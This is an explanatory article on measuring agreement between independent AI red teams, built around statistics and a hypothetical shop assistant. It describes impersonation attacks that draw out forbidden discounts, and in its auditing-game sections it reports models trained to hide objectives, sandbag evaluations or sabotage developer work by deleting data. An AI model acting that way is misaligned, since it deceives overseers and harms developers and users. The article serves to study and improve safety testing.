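# How consistently different red teams find the same AI failure modes

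## What would it mean for two red teams to find the same failure?

An AI red team is a group, human or automated, that looks for ways an AI system can fail by trying to make it fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812 and in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency took up the idea in the 1980s to test the security of classified computer systems, and AI developers have since applied it to chatbots, image generators and software agents. Developers use red teams' reports to decide what to repair and whether to release a system, and outsiders often treat the reports as evidence of safety. Both groups assume that a second competent team, working independently on the same system, would have reported much the same failures, but people rarely check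 this assumption.

### From scope to report

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company organizes this testing. OpenAI first decides which risks to investigate and recruits suitable testers. Its priorities included natural sciences and cybersecurity for the language model GPT-4, and were misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. It then chooses which version to test, which may be an early snapshot without safety measures or the product as customers will get it, and gives the testers instructions and an interface. The testers type a request, read the reply, change the request and try again. When something goes wrong, they record the exchange, the kind of problem, a risk level and their reasons for choosing that level. Afterwards, the company determines which examples break one of its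 policies and whether it needs a new policy for any that existing ones don't cover.

The target is the exact system under test, including its model version, settings, tools and safeguards. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, 495 people attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which ran behind a separate safety filter called WildGuard. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that the judges, while reading the entries, discovered that the filter sent harmful requests back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking them, and that this made the system easier to break. The hackers could not see how the filter handled these requests. A team that attacked the same model with a filter that always blocked would have been testing a different target, probably without knowing it.

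A finding is a failure as a team reports it. A failure mode is a repeatable way in which the target goes wrong, so one bad output does not establish one. The DEF CON judges received 200 reports, and they most often sent one back because it showed a single instance of a known problem rather than a systematic flaw. They ended up paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for showing that the model failed in a general way.

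Very little of this procedure is standard. Participants at a December 2024 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledged that the field had no best practices. Work on a common specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, began only in April 2025. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Some gave testers thirty minutes and others two weeks. One simply asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk area and divided it into subcategories. They conclude that two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same class of harm may have instructions that share almost no properties. Some teams have much less freedom than these instructions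 allow. An interviewee in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teamers at work, belonged to one that worked from a predetermined list of keywords.

### Searching and judging

Red teaming combines searching for failures that nobody has listed with judging whether a given output counts as a failure. Teams can agree on one of these tasks while differing on the other.

Testers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can speak, found that it would sometimes answer in an imitation of the user's own voice. A second team might easily have tested other things and missed this, but most people who heard the recording would presumably agree that something had gone wrong. Other replies are hard to judge even after someone has found them. The DEF CON judges had to make hard calls because some depictions of religious figures are taboo or illegal in one culture and celebrated in another, and because some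 answers are harmful only if the person asking means harm. They also changed their standard. At the end of the first day they stopped paying for single-prompt jailbreaks (prompts that hide the user's intent to get past the safeguards), so a report that earned $50 on Friday could have earned nothing on Saturday.

The same event also shows how much two searches can differ. A security engineer spent his time looking for ways around the filter. A policy researcher noticed that OLMo's documentation could be read as offering legal advice, and showed the model giving such advice, some of it wrong. Both started with the same model and written rubric, and the judges accepted both kinds of flaw.

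This limits what any study of agreement can prove. If two teams grade the same hundred transcripts alike, researchers learn something about how the teams judge, but not whether either team would have produced those transcripts.

### Teams A and B

Suppose a garden furniture shop puts an assistant on its website. The assistant answers questions about products and may issue discount codes of up to 10 per cent. Red teams A and B each get a week with an identical copy and do not talk to each other.

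Team A reports two findings. One tester wrote that she was the store manager, and the assistant issued a 60 per cent discount code. Another asked whether the pine bench could stand outside all winter, and the assistant said yes, contrary to the care leaflet. Team A ranks the discount as more serious.

Team B reports three failures. One tester haggled for forty messages and got a 50 per cent discount code. Another claimed to be the store manager and got next month's unannounced sale prices. A third tester asked if the pine bench needs a cover in January, and the assistant said it does not. Team B ranks the bench answer first, because honest customers will ask about it every week and bring back rotten benches. It ranks the haggling last, because hardly anyone will type forty messages for a cheap chair.

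| Level | Team A | Team B | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Testers can make the assistant fail | Testers can make the assistant fail | Complete |
| Kind of harm | Excess discount; wrong product advice | Excess discount; wrong product advice; leaked prices | Two of three kinds |
| Mechanism | Trusts an unproven claim of rank; has the bench facts wrong | Trusts an unproven claim of rank; has the bench facts wrong; drops its rule under long pressure | Two of three mechanisms |
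| Exact input | Two messages | Two other messages and a long conversation | None |
| Severity rank | Discount first, bench last | Bench first, discount last | Reversed |

So the teams agree completely, mostly, or not at all, depending on the level at which their findings are compared. The rows for harm and mechanism have the same score but pair different findings. Team A's 60 per cent code matches Team B's haggling when findings are compared by harm, but matches the leaked sale prices when they are compared by mechanism. A match at a finer level therefore doesn't guarantee a match at the level above.

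Agreement at the top level of the table is easy to reach. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the work of Microsoft's red team, cites theoretical and experimental evidence that a long enough prompt can elicit any output to which a language model gives a probability above zero. If so, nearly every pair of diligent teams will conclude that nearly every system can fail. Agreement on the exact input, at the other extreme, is rare because people can phrase one request in countless ways. A statement that two teams "found the same problems" therefore means little unless it specifies the level at which their findings match. The same is true of formulas that turn two lists of findings into a percentage.

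Microsoft's format for recording a finding separates most of these levels, with entries for the system, the actor the testers imitate, the steps they took, the weakness that made the attack possible, and the impact. The actor matters for severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker forces it out, which is roughly Team B's reason for worrying about the bench.

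The mechanism matters most for repair, but it is also the hardest level to see. The mechanisms in the example are known because the example is invented, whereas a real team has only a transcript. Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that when a prompt draws out a harmful reply, testers often do not know how likely it is to do so again and have little insight into why it worked. Team A is guessing that the claim to be a manager secured the discount. The team could check by trying other job titles and by asking for the same discount without a title. If neither team runs such checks, anyone who later matches their findings by mechanism will only be comparing guesses.

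### Repeatable, reproducible, valid

In the science of measurement, repeatability is how far the same team gets the same result when it tests again, and reproducibility is how far a different team gets the same result on the same target. The US standards institute, NIST (1994), reserves repeatability for measurements that share the procedure, observer, instrument and place and follow each other within a short time. Reproducibility covers measurements under changed conditions, and a valid statement of it has to specify which conditions changed. If Team B had also had a newer model version, another week and longer instructions, we couldn't tell whether the team caused the difference between the lists. Usage of these terms varies. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains that the computing society swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020, and "reproduced"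 there now means a different team with the same experimental setup.

Repeatability is hard to measure when the team is human. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners fingerprints they had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them they had seen them before. This would be harder with red teamers, because they would remember their best attacks and the developer may well have replaced the target after seven months. An automated red team can at least be restarted with no memory of its earlier attacks.

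Neither property makes a finding worth having. The finding must also be valid. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines validity as the extent to which an instrument measures what it purports to measure. For a red team, this means that its findings are the failures that matter. The paper gives the example of a tester who counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe. Any number of teams could apply that test and agree perfectly, but their findings would not be valid.

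One published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, each supposed to break a provider's usage policy, included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that a helpful answer to one would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless. Two teams that both relied on this set would report many of the same failures, but many of the responses they reported would not be real failures.

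People also make the same mistakes without sharing a list. In the fingerprint research, 85 per cent of examiners wrongly declared at least once that two prints from the same finger came from different sources, and different examiners often made this mistake on the same pair. Red teams can make the same mistakes because they read about the same attacks and may take their categories of harm from the same developer. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which reports a public red-teaming exercise, repeats the criticism that in-house teams favour the developer's categories over those users might come up with. Two teams that share the developer's categories will tend to miss the same failures, and comparing their lists will not reveal them.

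A failure that only one team finds may still be real. Red teaming often serves to show that a failure can happen, and one good demonstration is enough for that. The policy researcher's discovery about legal advice led the Allen Institute to change OLMo's documentation, regardless of how many other hackers had missed it. To check a lone finding, a second team should replay it from the first team's notes, which is much easier than discovering it afresh. Even a replay can mislead, because language models answer partly at random, so two teams can try the same input and report opposite results. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that if an input produces the failure once in a hundred attempts, a team that sends it 392 times has a 98 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once, while a team that sends it only once has a 1 per cent chance.

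### What depends on the answer

CSET warns that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, so a clean report does not show that a model is safe. A clean report is more reassuring if another team would probably have returned one too. If Team B regularly finds serious failures that Team A missed, a clean report from Team A is not enough to justify a release. This matters more now because Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, while Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are many questions about the state of the science.

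Repairs raise the same difficulty. Suppose the furniture shop blocks the phrase "store manager". Team A's message no longer works, so the shop has fixed the failure at the level of the exact input, but a customer who claims to be the regional director still gets 60 per cent off. The shop then hires a fresh team, which reports no trouble with discounts. That could mean the repair works, or that the team never tried to get a discount. If three in ten fresh teams find this flaw when it is present, the other seven would report no trouble even if the shop had repaired nothing.

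Differences between red teams can also complicate comparisons between systems. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a public tracker that shows large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, doing worst. Such a ranking is easiest to defend when the same testers run the same tests on every model. When each developer's own team tests its own model, a gap between two reports may come from the models or from the teams. Using the same judge for every system does not entirely remove the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both truly fail on half of all attempts and an automated judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems, it puts one system's failure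 rate at 46 per cent and the other's at 60.

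## How is agreement between two lists of failures measured?

Suppose the furniture shop keeps both red teams on for another month. Team A ends up with 12 failures and Team B with 8, and 4 failures are on both lists. Any-two agreement is the number of shared failures divided by the number of distinct failures across the two lists, here 4 out of 16, or 25 per cent. Positive specific agreement is twice the number of shared failures divided by the combined length of the lists, here 8 out of 20, or 40 per cent. A third statistic, kappa, could show that the same lists agree no better than chance. All three results would be arithmetically correct, but they all depend on the count of 4 shared failures, which itself involves a good deal of judgement.

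### From two piles of reports to two lists

Usability researchers have faced this problem for decades. In a usability test, evaluators watch people use software and list the problems those people have, and different evaluators produce different lists. *Argumentation Models for Usability Problem Analysis in Individual and Collaborative Settings* (Hvannberg, Law and Halldorsdottir, 2018) divides combining such lists into two steps. The analyst first removes duplicates within each list, then merges the lists. If three of Team A's testers each wrote up the store-manager trick, skipping the first step would credit Team A with three failures instead of one.

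Real reports can be hard to match. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing* (Lauesen and Musgrove, 2005) describes how Musgrove reduced about 600 reports by 17 professional teams on one hotel's booking website to 145 distinct problems. Some reports contained two problems. Some teams reported the same problem twice, and others suggested a change without stating the problem. One team praised the one-screen layout that another found annoying. Of the 145 problems, 54 (37 per cent) were each reported by only one team. A separate count of the same teams' reports found 340 issues, of which 60 per cent were each reported by only one team. The teams look much more consistent in the first count than in the second, although both counts used the same reports.

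Much of this comes from entries that don't match one to one. In a 2006 study, Capra had 44 evaluators watch the same recording of four people using a film website. Of the 378 problem descriptions she had to interpret, only 151 covered exactly one problem that the same evaluator described nowhere else. In 101 cases, a single description covered several problems.

Suppose Team A has one entry about the assistant getting outdoor wood care wrong, while Team B has separate entries for pine, teak and oak. If the analyst merges Team B's three entries, the lists have 12 and 8 failures, with 4 shared. If Team A's transcripts cover all three woods, the analyst could just as well split Team A's entry into three, which gives lists of 14 and 10, with 6 shared. Any-two agreement then rises from 25 to 33 per cent. Splitting an entry that only one team has would lower it.

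### When are two failures the same?

Capra's rule was that two problems are the same if fixing either one also fixes the other. The rule is sensible for people deciding what to repair, but its result depends on the repair they have in mind. In their first week, Team A got a discount code by claiming to be the store manager, and Team B got next month's sale prices in the same way. If the shop makes managers log in, it repairs both failures. If it makes the checkout refuse any code above 10 per cent, it repairs only Team A's. In a similar case, two teams complained of black text on dark green, each on a different screen. Musgrove counted the complaints as one problem because a careful developer who heard of either would correct both.

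Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008), in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, gave 52 novice evaluators the same set of descriptions and one of four techniques for matching them. Both the number of groups and the descriptions grouped together varied with the technique. According to Hvannberg and colleagues, people who matched by the change needed to remove a problem agreed with each other least. This casts some doubt on rules like Capra's, though her judges practised on two reports and discussed them with her before they began.

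Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novices run usability tests and then match the resulting problems, alone and in teams, while ten experts independently matched the same problems. Agreement between evaluators was about 40 per cent, and it was similar whoever did the matching. But the individuals, teams and experts fundamentally disagreed about which problems were similar. A second matcher reaching the same percentage is therefore weak evidence that either matcher paired the right findings. Hornbæk and Frøkjær also drop the assumption that a correct matching exists.

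Partial matches often make agreement hard to measure. Team A might report that the assistant accepts any claim about who the user is, and Team B that it accepts a customer's claim to be a courier. Fixing Team A's failure also fixes Team B's, but not the reverse, so Capra's rule counts them as different. Suppose the analyst finds two such pairs among the entries left over after the 4 clear matches. If the analyst counts each pair as two different failures, any-two agreement stays at 25 per cent. If each pair counts as a match, there are 6 shared failures out of 14, or 43 per cent. Half credit for each pair gives 5 out of 15, or 33 per cent. No statistical argument can establish which figure is right, so it is probably most honest to publish both the strict and the lenient figures.

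Matchers can at least avoid influencing each other or favouring a team. Capra's three judges worked separately and could not see the severity ratings or whether a professional or a student had written the report. A match counted if two of the three proposed it, and Capra decided on the matches that only one had proposed. Building the final list of 41 problems and matching every report to it took about 170 hours. The case for having matchers work in pairs is less clear. In *Consolidation of usability problems with novice evaluators* (2020), 45 people merged four lists either alone or with a partner, with no significant difference. Hvannberg and Law, who watched only eight novices, found that pairs merged or discarded problems that individuals tended to keep.

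If matchers work independently, researchers can also report how well they agreed, as researchers comparing hazard analyses in a clinic did for their two matchers. Many researchers do not state their rule for matching problems. In *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, Sauro collected 33 agreement figures from the usability literature and found only one study that defined when two descriptions meant the same problem.

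### Coarser categories, higher agreement

The analyst also chooses how finely to sort the findings. Here are the shop's 16 distinct failures, grouped by kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Only Team A | Only Team B | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess discount | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong product advice | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Leaked information | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| False delivery promise | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Insulting reply | 1 | 0 | 0 |
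| All failures | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Comparing kinds of harm instead of failures raises any-two agreement from 25 to 80 per cent, and positive specific agreement from 40 to 89 per cent. Team A found five kinds of harm and Team B found four, all of which Team A also found. False delivery promises now count as agreement, although the teams found three between them and none in common.

Kappa also rises in real data when findings are grouped more coarsely. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* (Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues, 2017) compares the reports of two radiologists who independently listed every lesion they saw in whole-body scans of 84 children. Kappa was 0.819 across 95 possible sites in each child, 0.835 with the sites grouped into nine regions, and 0.919 when the comparison was only whether each radiologist had found any lesion in a child.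 The increase is modest because the radiologists agreed well to begin with.

Merging categories can raise measured agreement, and there is more room for this when agreement is weak. The annotators in *Reliability and type of consumer health documents on the World Wide Web* sorted web pages into five classes of reliability and could not reliably tell "probably" from "possibly". Merging the classes into three raised one pair's raw agreement on a test set from 33 to 70 per cent, without anyone reviewing the pages again. Looser rules for matching individual findings also raise agreement. In *Natural language processing of radiology reports for the detection of thromboembolic diseases*, a linguist and a physician marked passages in ten reports. Their agreement score was 77.3 out of 100 when their marks had to match exactly and 87.8 under a looser rule.

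A coarse comparison may be enough for a regulator who only wants to know whether both teams found that the assistant leaks information. But the 80 per cent figure is misleading for a developer who has to decide whether one team's list of repairs is complete.

### What each overlap figure is good for

Any-two agreement is useful for measuring what share of all the failures found by two teams was found by both. When there are more than two teams, researchers calculate it for every pair and take the average. Lewis and Sauro, in *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, give an example with four evaluators, who found 14, 17, 21 and 26 problems. Agreement between the six pairs ranged from 25 to 48 per cent, with an average of 41 per cent.

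Positive specific agreement is the share of entries across both lists that also appear on the other team's list. The two lists contain 20 entries in total, and 8 of them (4 on each list) have a match, so positive specific agreement is 8/20, or 0.40. If any-two agreement is *J*, positive specific agreement is 2*J*/(1 + *J*), which is always at least as high as *J*. Here *J* is 0.25, and the formula gives 0.5/1.25, again 0.40. Positive specific agreement of 40 per cent in one study is therefore the same level of agreement as any-two agreement of 25 per cent in another.

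Law and Hvannberg derive the same expression, 2*J*/(1 + *J*), from probabilities in *Analysis of Combinatorial User Effect in International Usability Tests*. If every failure is equally easy to find and each team independently finds any given one with probability *p*, both teams find a share *p*² of the failures and at least one team finds 2*p* − *p*². Any-two agreement, *J*, is the first share divided by the second, and solving for *p* gives the expression. When *J* is 0.25, for example, each team had a 40 per cent chance of finding any particular failure. Law and Hvannberg acknowledge that the assumptions are unrealistic, because some problems are much easier to find than others.

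A buyer usually wants to distinguish between the teams, and neither figure does that. Team A found 4 of Team B's 8 failures, or half, while Team B found 4 of Team A's 12, or a third. If the shop had hired only Team A, it would have missed half of the failures Team B found.

The difference in length also limits how high the symmetrical figures can go. Even if all 8 of Team B's failures had been on Team A's list, any-two agreement would have been 8 out of 12, or 67 per cent, and positive specific agreement 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent. If Team A had listed 40 failures, including all 8 of Team B's, any-two agreement would have been only 20 per cent. A low figure may therefore mean only that one team had more time. Publishing the lengths of both lists lets readers work out the highest possible figure.

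Another measure is the average share of all known failures that each team found, but it can overstate agreement. Team A found 12 of 16 and Team B found 8 of 16, for an average of 62.5 per cent. As Sauro points out, however, the known failures are only those that somebody in the comparison has found, so a single evaluator always scores 100 per cent, and two evaluators with no findings in common still average 50 per cent.

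### Why kappa fails for open search

None of these measures allows for luck. Kappa was designed to do so. It takes the observed rate of agreement, subtracts the rate expected by chance, and divides the result by the most that could have been gained over chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

In Lewis and Sauro's example, two researchers each fill in a 50-item checklist about a piece of software. They both answer yes to 25 items and no to 15, and they differ on 10, so they agree on 80 per cent. Each says yes to 60 per cent of the items. If they answered at random at that rate, on average they would both say yes to 36 per cent and both say no to 16 per cent, and so would agree on 52 per cent. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement and is (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.58.

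The calculation needs the 15 items to which both researchers said no. For two red teams, the equivalent is the number of failures that both teams missed, and nobody can count those. An analyst who wants a kappa has to put in a number, and the result depends on it:

| Failures that both teams missed | Kappa for lists of 12 and 8 with 4 shared |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 |
| 8 | 0 |
| 84 | 0.34 |
| 984 | 0.39 |

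With 8 joint misses, there are 24 failures in all. Team A found half of them and Team B found a third, so if they had searched independently, they would be expected to share a sixth, or 4. They do share 4, so kappa is zero. (Capture–recapture methods use this reasoning in reverse to estimate how many failures remain unseen.) With 984 joint misses, there are 1,000 failures, and two independent lists of these lengths would share about 0.1 failures on average, far fewer than the 4 these teams share.

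The last column is heading for 0.40, the positive specific agreement, and this is a general result. Write *s* for the shared failures, *a* and *b* for those that only Team A or only Team B found, and *m* for the joint misses. Kappa is then

2(*sm* − *ab*) / [(*a* + *b*)(*s* + *a* + *b* + *m*) + 2(*sm* − *ab*)]

As *m* grows, the terms without *m* become negligible, and dividing the remaining terms by *m* gives 2*s*/(*a* + *b* + 2*s*), which is positive specific agreement. Hripcsak (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, stated this result for studies in which people search the internet or mark phrases in a text and the number of things they left unmarked is indefinite. He also showed that the average positive specific agreement among pairs of experts equals their average F-measure, a score that computer scientists use to compare a program's output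 with a reference list. The F-measure is the same whichever list serves as the reference. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, checked the convergence numerically. For 227 shared items and 81 unshared ones, kappa was 0.675 with 192 joint negatives and rose towards the F-measure of 0.849 as that number increased to nearly 40,000.

Carpentier and colleagues had the same difficulty measuring agreement between radiologists, who listed the lesions they saw but not the sites where they saw none. Two radiologists agreed on 173 of 249 lesions, but their kappa was −0.129 when the number of sites both had found clear was set to zero. Kappa was 0.789 assuming 17 possible sites per child, and 0.820 assuming an unlimited number. Carpentier and colleagues therefore recommend the formula for an unlimited number when the possible findings are too many to list. When the possible findings are few, they prefer an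 ordinary kappa, because the unlimited formula gives the highest value that kappa could take.

This matters for red teams that work from a checklist. If Teams A and B had both gone through the same 24 prescribed tests, the 8 joint misses would be a real count and their kappa would be zero. In an open search, the limit of 0.40 is easier to defend, but it still oversimplifies chance agreement. Both teams try the well-known tricks first rather than picking at random from thousands of conceivable failures, and some of their overlap will reflect that.

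### Judging a fixed set of items

Kappa is suited to cases where everyone judges the same complete set of items, such as 100 transcripts that each judge marks as harmful or harmless. Cohen's kappa, the version above, is for two judges. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two, and *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* used it for that reason. Krippendorff's alpha can also handle ordered grades and missing ratings, according to *Similarity corpus on microbial transcriptional regulation*, so it suits a panel whose members have each read only some of the transcripts.

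Kappa can be low even when two judges agree on nearly every transcript, if harmful transcripts are rare. Suppose both judges mark 94 of 100 transcripts harmless and 1 harmful, and disagree about the other 5. They agree 95 per cent of the time, but because both nearly always answer "harmless", they would agree about 93 per cent of the time by chance, so kappa is only 0.26. If harmful and harmless transcripts had been about equally common, the same 95 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.90.

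*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) regards this as a bias in kappa and argues for Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For two judges and two possible answers, the formula for chance agreement in *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* reduces to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two judges' shares of items marked harmful. In the example, π is 0.035, so chance agreement is about 7 per cent and AC1 is 0.95.

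I̶t is tempting to prefer the friendlier number.

 

The two judges agreed on only one of the six transcripts that either marked as harmful, which is a concern for anyone relying on them to catch harmful replies. Kappa reflects this disagreement, whereas AC1 mostly reflects their agreement on harmless replies. The simplest safeguard is to publish the four counts: the transcripts both judges marked as harmful, those both marked as harmless, and those only the first or only the second marked as harmful.

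Kappa and AC1 also need separate scales for interpretation. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same set of psychiatric diagnoses, and notes that a common scale labels the first value "moderate" and the second "substantial". That scale was made for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1.

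### Agreement on severity

Teams that find the same failures may still disagree about which to fix first. Spearman's correlation is the usual measure of agreement between two rankings. It is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when they are reversed. Both teams must have ranked the same items, and Teams A and B have only 4 in common. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, so even a perfect match would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Capra could not use Spearman's correlation across her full list of problems because her evaluators had rated only those they found themselves, on average 22 per cent of the list.

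For each pair of evaluators with some problems in common, she instead divided the number of problems that both called severe by the number that at least one called severe. The average was 46 per cent. Any-two agreement on the 18 problems that her judges considered severe was 48 per cent, but it dropped to 27 per cent when evaluators counted as finding a problem only if they had also marked it as severe.

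A better design has everyone rate the merged list. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators each choose the ten most severe of 93 problems, and no problem was on all four lists. Law and Hvannberg had two evaluators rate every problem on a master list as minor, moderate or severe, which gave a kappa of 0.64. The shop could give both teams all 16 failures without saying who had found them. Both teams would then rank the same failures, so a difference in their rankings could not come from a difference in what they had found.

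### How uncertain is the figure?

With only 16 distinct failures, the shop's 40 per cent agreement is an imprecise estimate. Carpentier and colleagues provide a confidence interval for positive specific agreement, *K*, calculated on the scale ln(*K*/(1 − *K*)). The variance on that scale is the number of distinct findings divided by the product of the number shared and the number unshared, here 16/(4 × 12), or one third. Converted back to percentages, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 18 to 67 per cent.

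Even this wide interval is too narrow, because it treats the findings as independent. A tester who discovers that the assistant accepts claims of rank will soon find several similar failures, while a team without such a tester may find none. Carpentier and colleagues had the same problem with lesions, which cluster in patients. They repeatedly drew whole patients at random, with all their lesions, and recalculated the figure each time. The equivalent for red teams is to draw whole teams.

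Treating pairs of teams as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. Capra's 44 evaluators form 946 pairs, and each evaluator belongs to 43 of them, so one unusual person affects all 43. Her standard error was so small that she left the error bars off her graph. One of her significance tests had 5,667 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information it assumed, although only 44 people had taken part.

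Lewis and Sauro note that nobody has published a standard error for any-two agreement, but leaving out one evaluator at a time gives a rough idea of how much the average depends on each. In their group of four, the average is 41 per cent, but it falls to 36 without one evaluator and rises to 45 without another. The shop cannot do this because it has only one pair, Teams A and B. More findings from these teams would narrow the interval around their own agreement, but the shop would need a third team to begin to learn whether another pair would agree as much.

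## What happens when several teams test the same AI system?

Few people have given one AI system to several independent red teams and compared the results. The closest approach is the auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and auditors try to find it without knowing what it is or how the model was trained. Because the organisers planted the flaw, they can tell whether an auditor has identified it correctly.

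### Four teams and one hidden objective

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to get high scores by exploiting mistakes in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. One supposed mistake was that the graders gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal this objective. Four teams then had up to three days to work out what was wrong with the model.

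Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not. Between them, the successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.

With only four teams, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. If each team had only a 19 per cent chance, three or more of the four would still succeed in about one game in 40, and if each had a chance just above 99 per cent, at least one would fail about as often. Leaving out the team with less access hardly narrows the range, because three successes out of three are compatible with any rate above about 29 per cent. The difference in access may well explain the one failure,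 but if access made no difference and exactly one team failed, it would be the restricted team one time in four.

The four teams form six pairs. In three pairs both teams found the objective, and in the other three only one did, so any-two agreement on this single flaw was 50 per cent. That figure can't be extended to everything the teams noticed, because they were scored on whether they identified the planted objective, and nobody compared their other findings across teams.

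Adding more human teams is difficult because people cannot replay the game once they know the answer, auditors differ in skill, and there are too few experts for a statistically useful sample, as Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains. Anthropic therefore gave the game to an AI agent, which solved it 13 per cent of the time alone and 42 per cent of the time when a further process pooled the findings of many runs. Such agents make larger games possible, but they are not interchangeable with people. Anthropic found that they sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person would not.

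### Different tools, different flaws

The largest successor, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), has 56 models instead of one. It covers 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any described the planted behaviour.

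With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. A version that could also read summaries of earlier conversations between the model and Petri, an automated testing tool, succeeded in 30.9 per cent. The two rates are similar, but the versions were good at finding different things.

| Hidden behaviour | Chat only | Chat and one further tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 with Petri summaries |
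| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 with Petri summaries |
| Argues against AI regulation | 1 of 16 runs | 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders |

The first two rows cover all four models with the behaviour, while the last covers only one model, which had learned the behaviour from documents. If each success rate in the first two rows was the same for all four models, two chat-only teams would both find the animal-welfare behaviour about 88 per cent of the time, but the excessive agreement only 7 per cent of the time. If one team had the Petri summaries instead, those figures would be 54 and 17 per cent. So the rate at which even these very similar auditors reproduce each other's findings depends on both the flaw and the tools.

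The Petri summaries changed where the agents looked. They came from a fixed set of test scenarios, many of which gave the model an opportunity for serious sabotage. Agents that read the summaries directly questioned the model about a third as often as chat-only agents did. Half of the agents that read them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which chat-only agents almost never raised. A human team that starts by reading an earlier team's report may be influenced in the same way, which is a reason to keep teams apart until they have finished.

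Teams also do not always use the tools they are given. One tool let the agent give the model plain text to continue, outside the usual chat format. Agents never used it in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and their overall success rate barely changed. Success rose to 58 per cent when a helper model generated varied texts and tried them all. If a report lists a team's tools but not how much the team used them, it may therefore not explain why that team found more than another.

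The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although the groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group a real, untested flaw would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that the original model had quirks of its own, so an agent could report a real problem and still fail the game. The rule about guesses is also generous, since a developer who received ten suspicions, one of them correct, would still have to find out which one.

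*AuditBench* has many more planted flaws than the first game but not really more teams, because sixteen runs of one agent are closer to one team trying sixteen times. How much those runs vary is a separate question. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) had five models but one team of auditors. Some of the models underperformed on purpose under certain conditions, which is called sandbagging, and the auditors could not reliably tell them from the others. Several teams using the same methods might all have reached the same wrong conclusions.

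### When the teams have the same transcripts

Auditors can disagree even when they run the same search. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) made three versions of a Claude model that sabotaged Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and two versions that did not. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit, using the same settings as for a real release. One human auditor then had two hours to study the results and decide which models were saboteurs.

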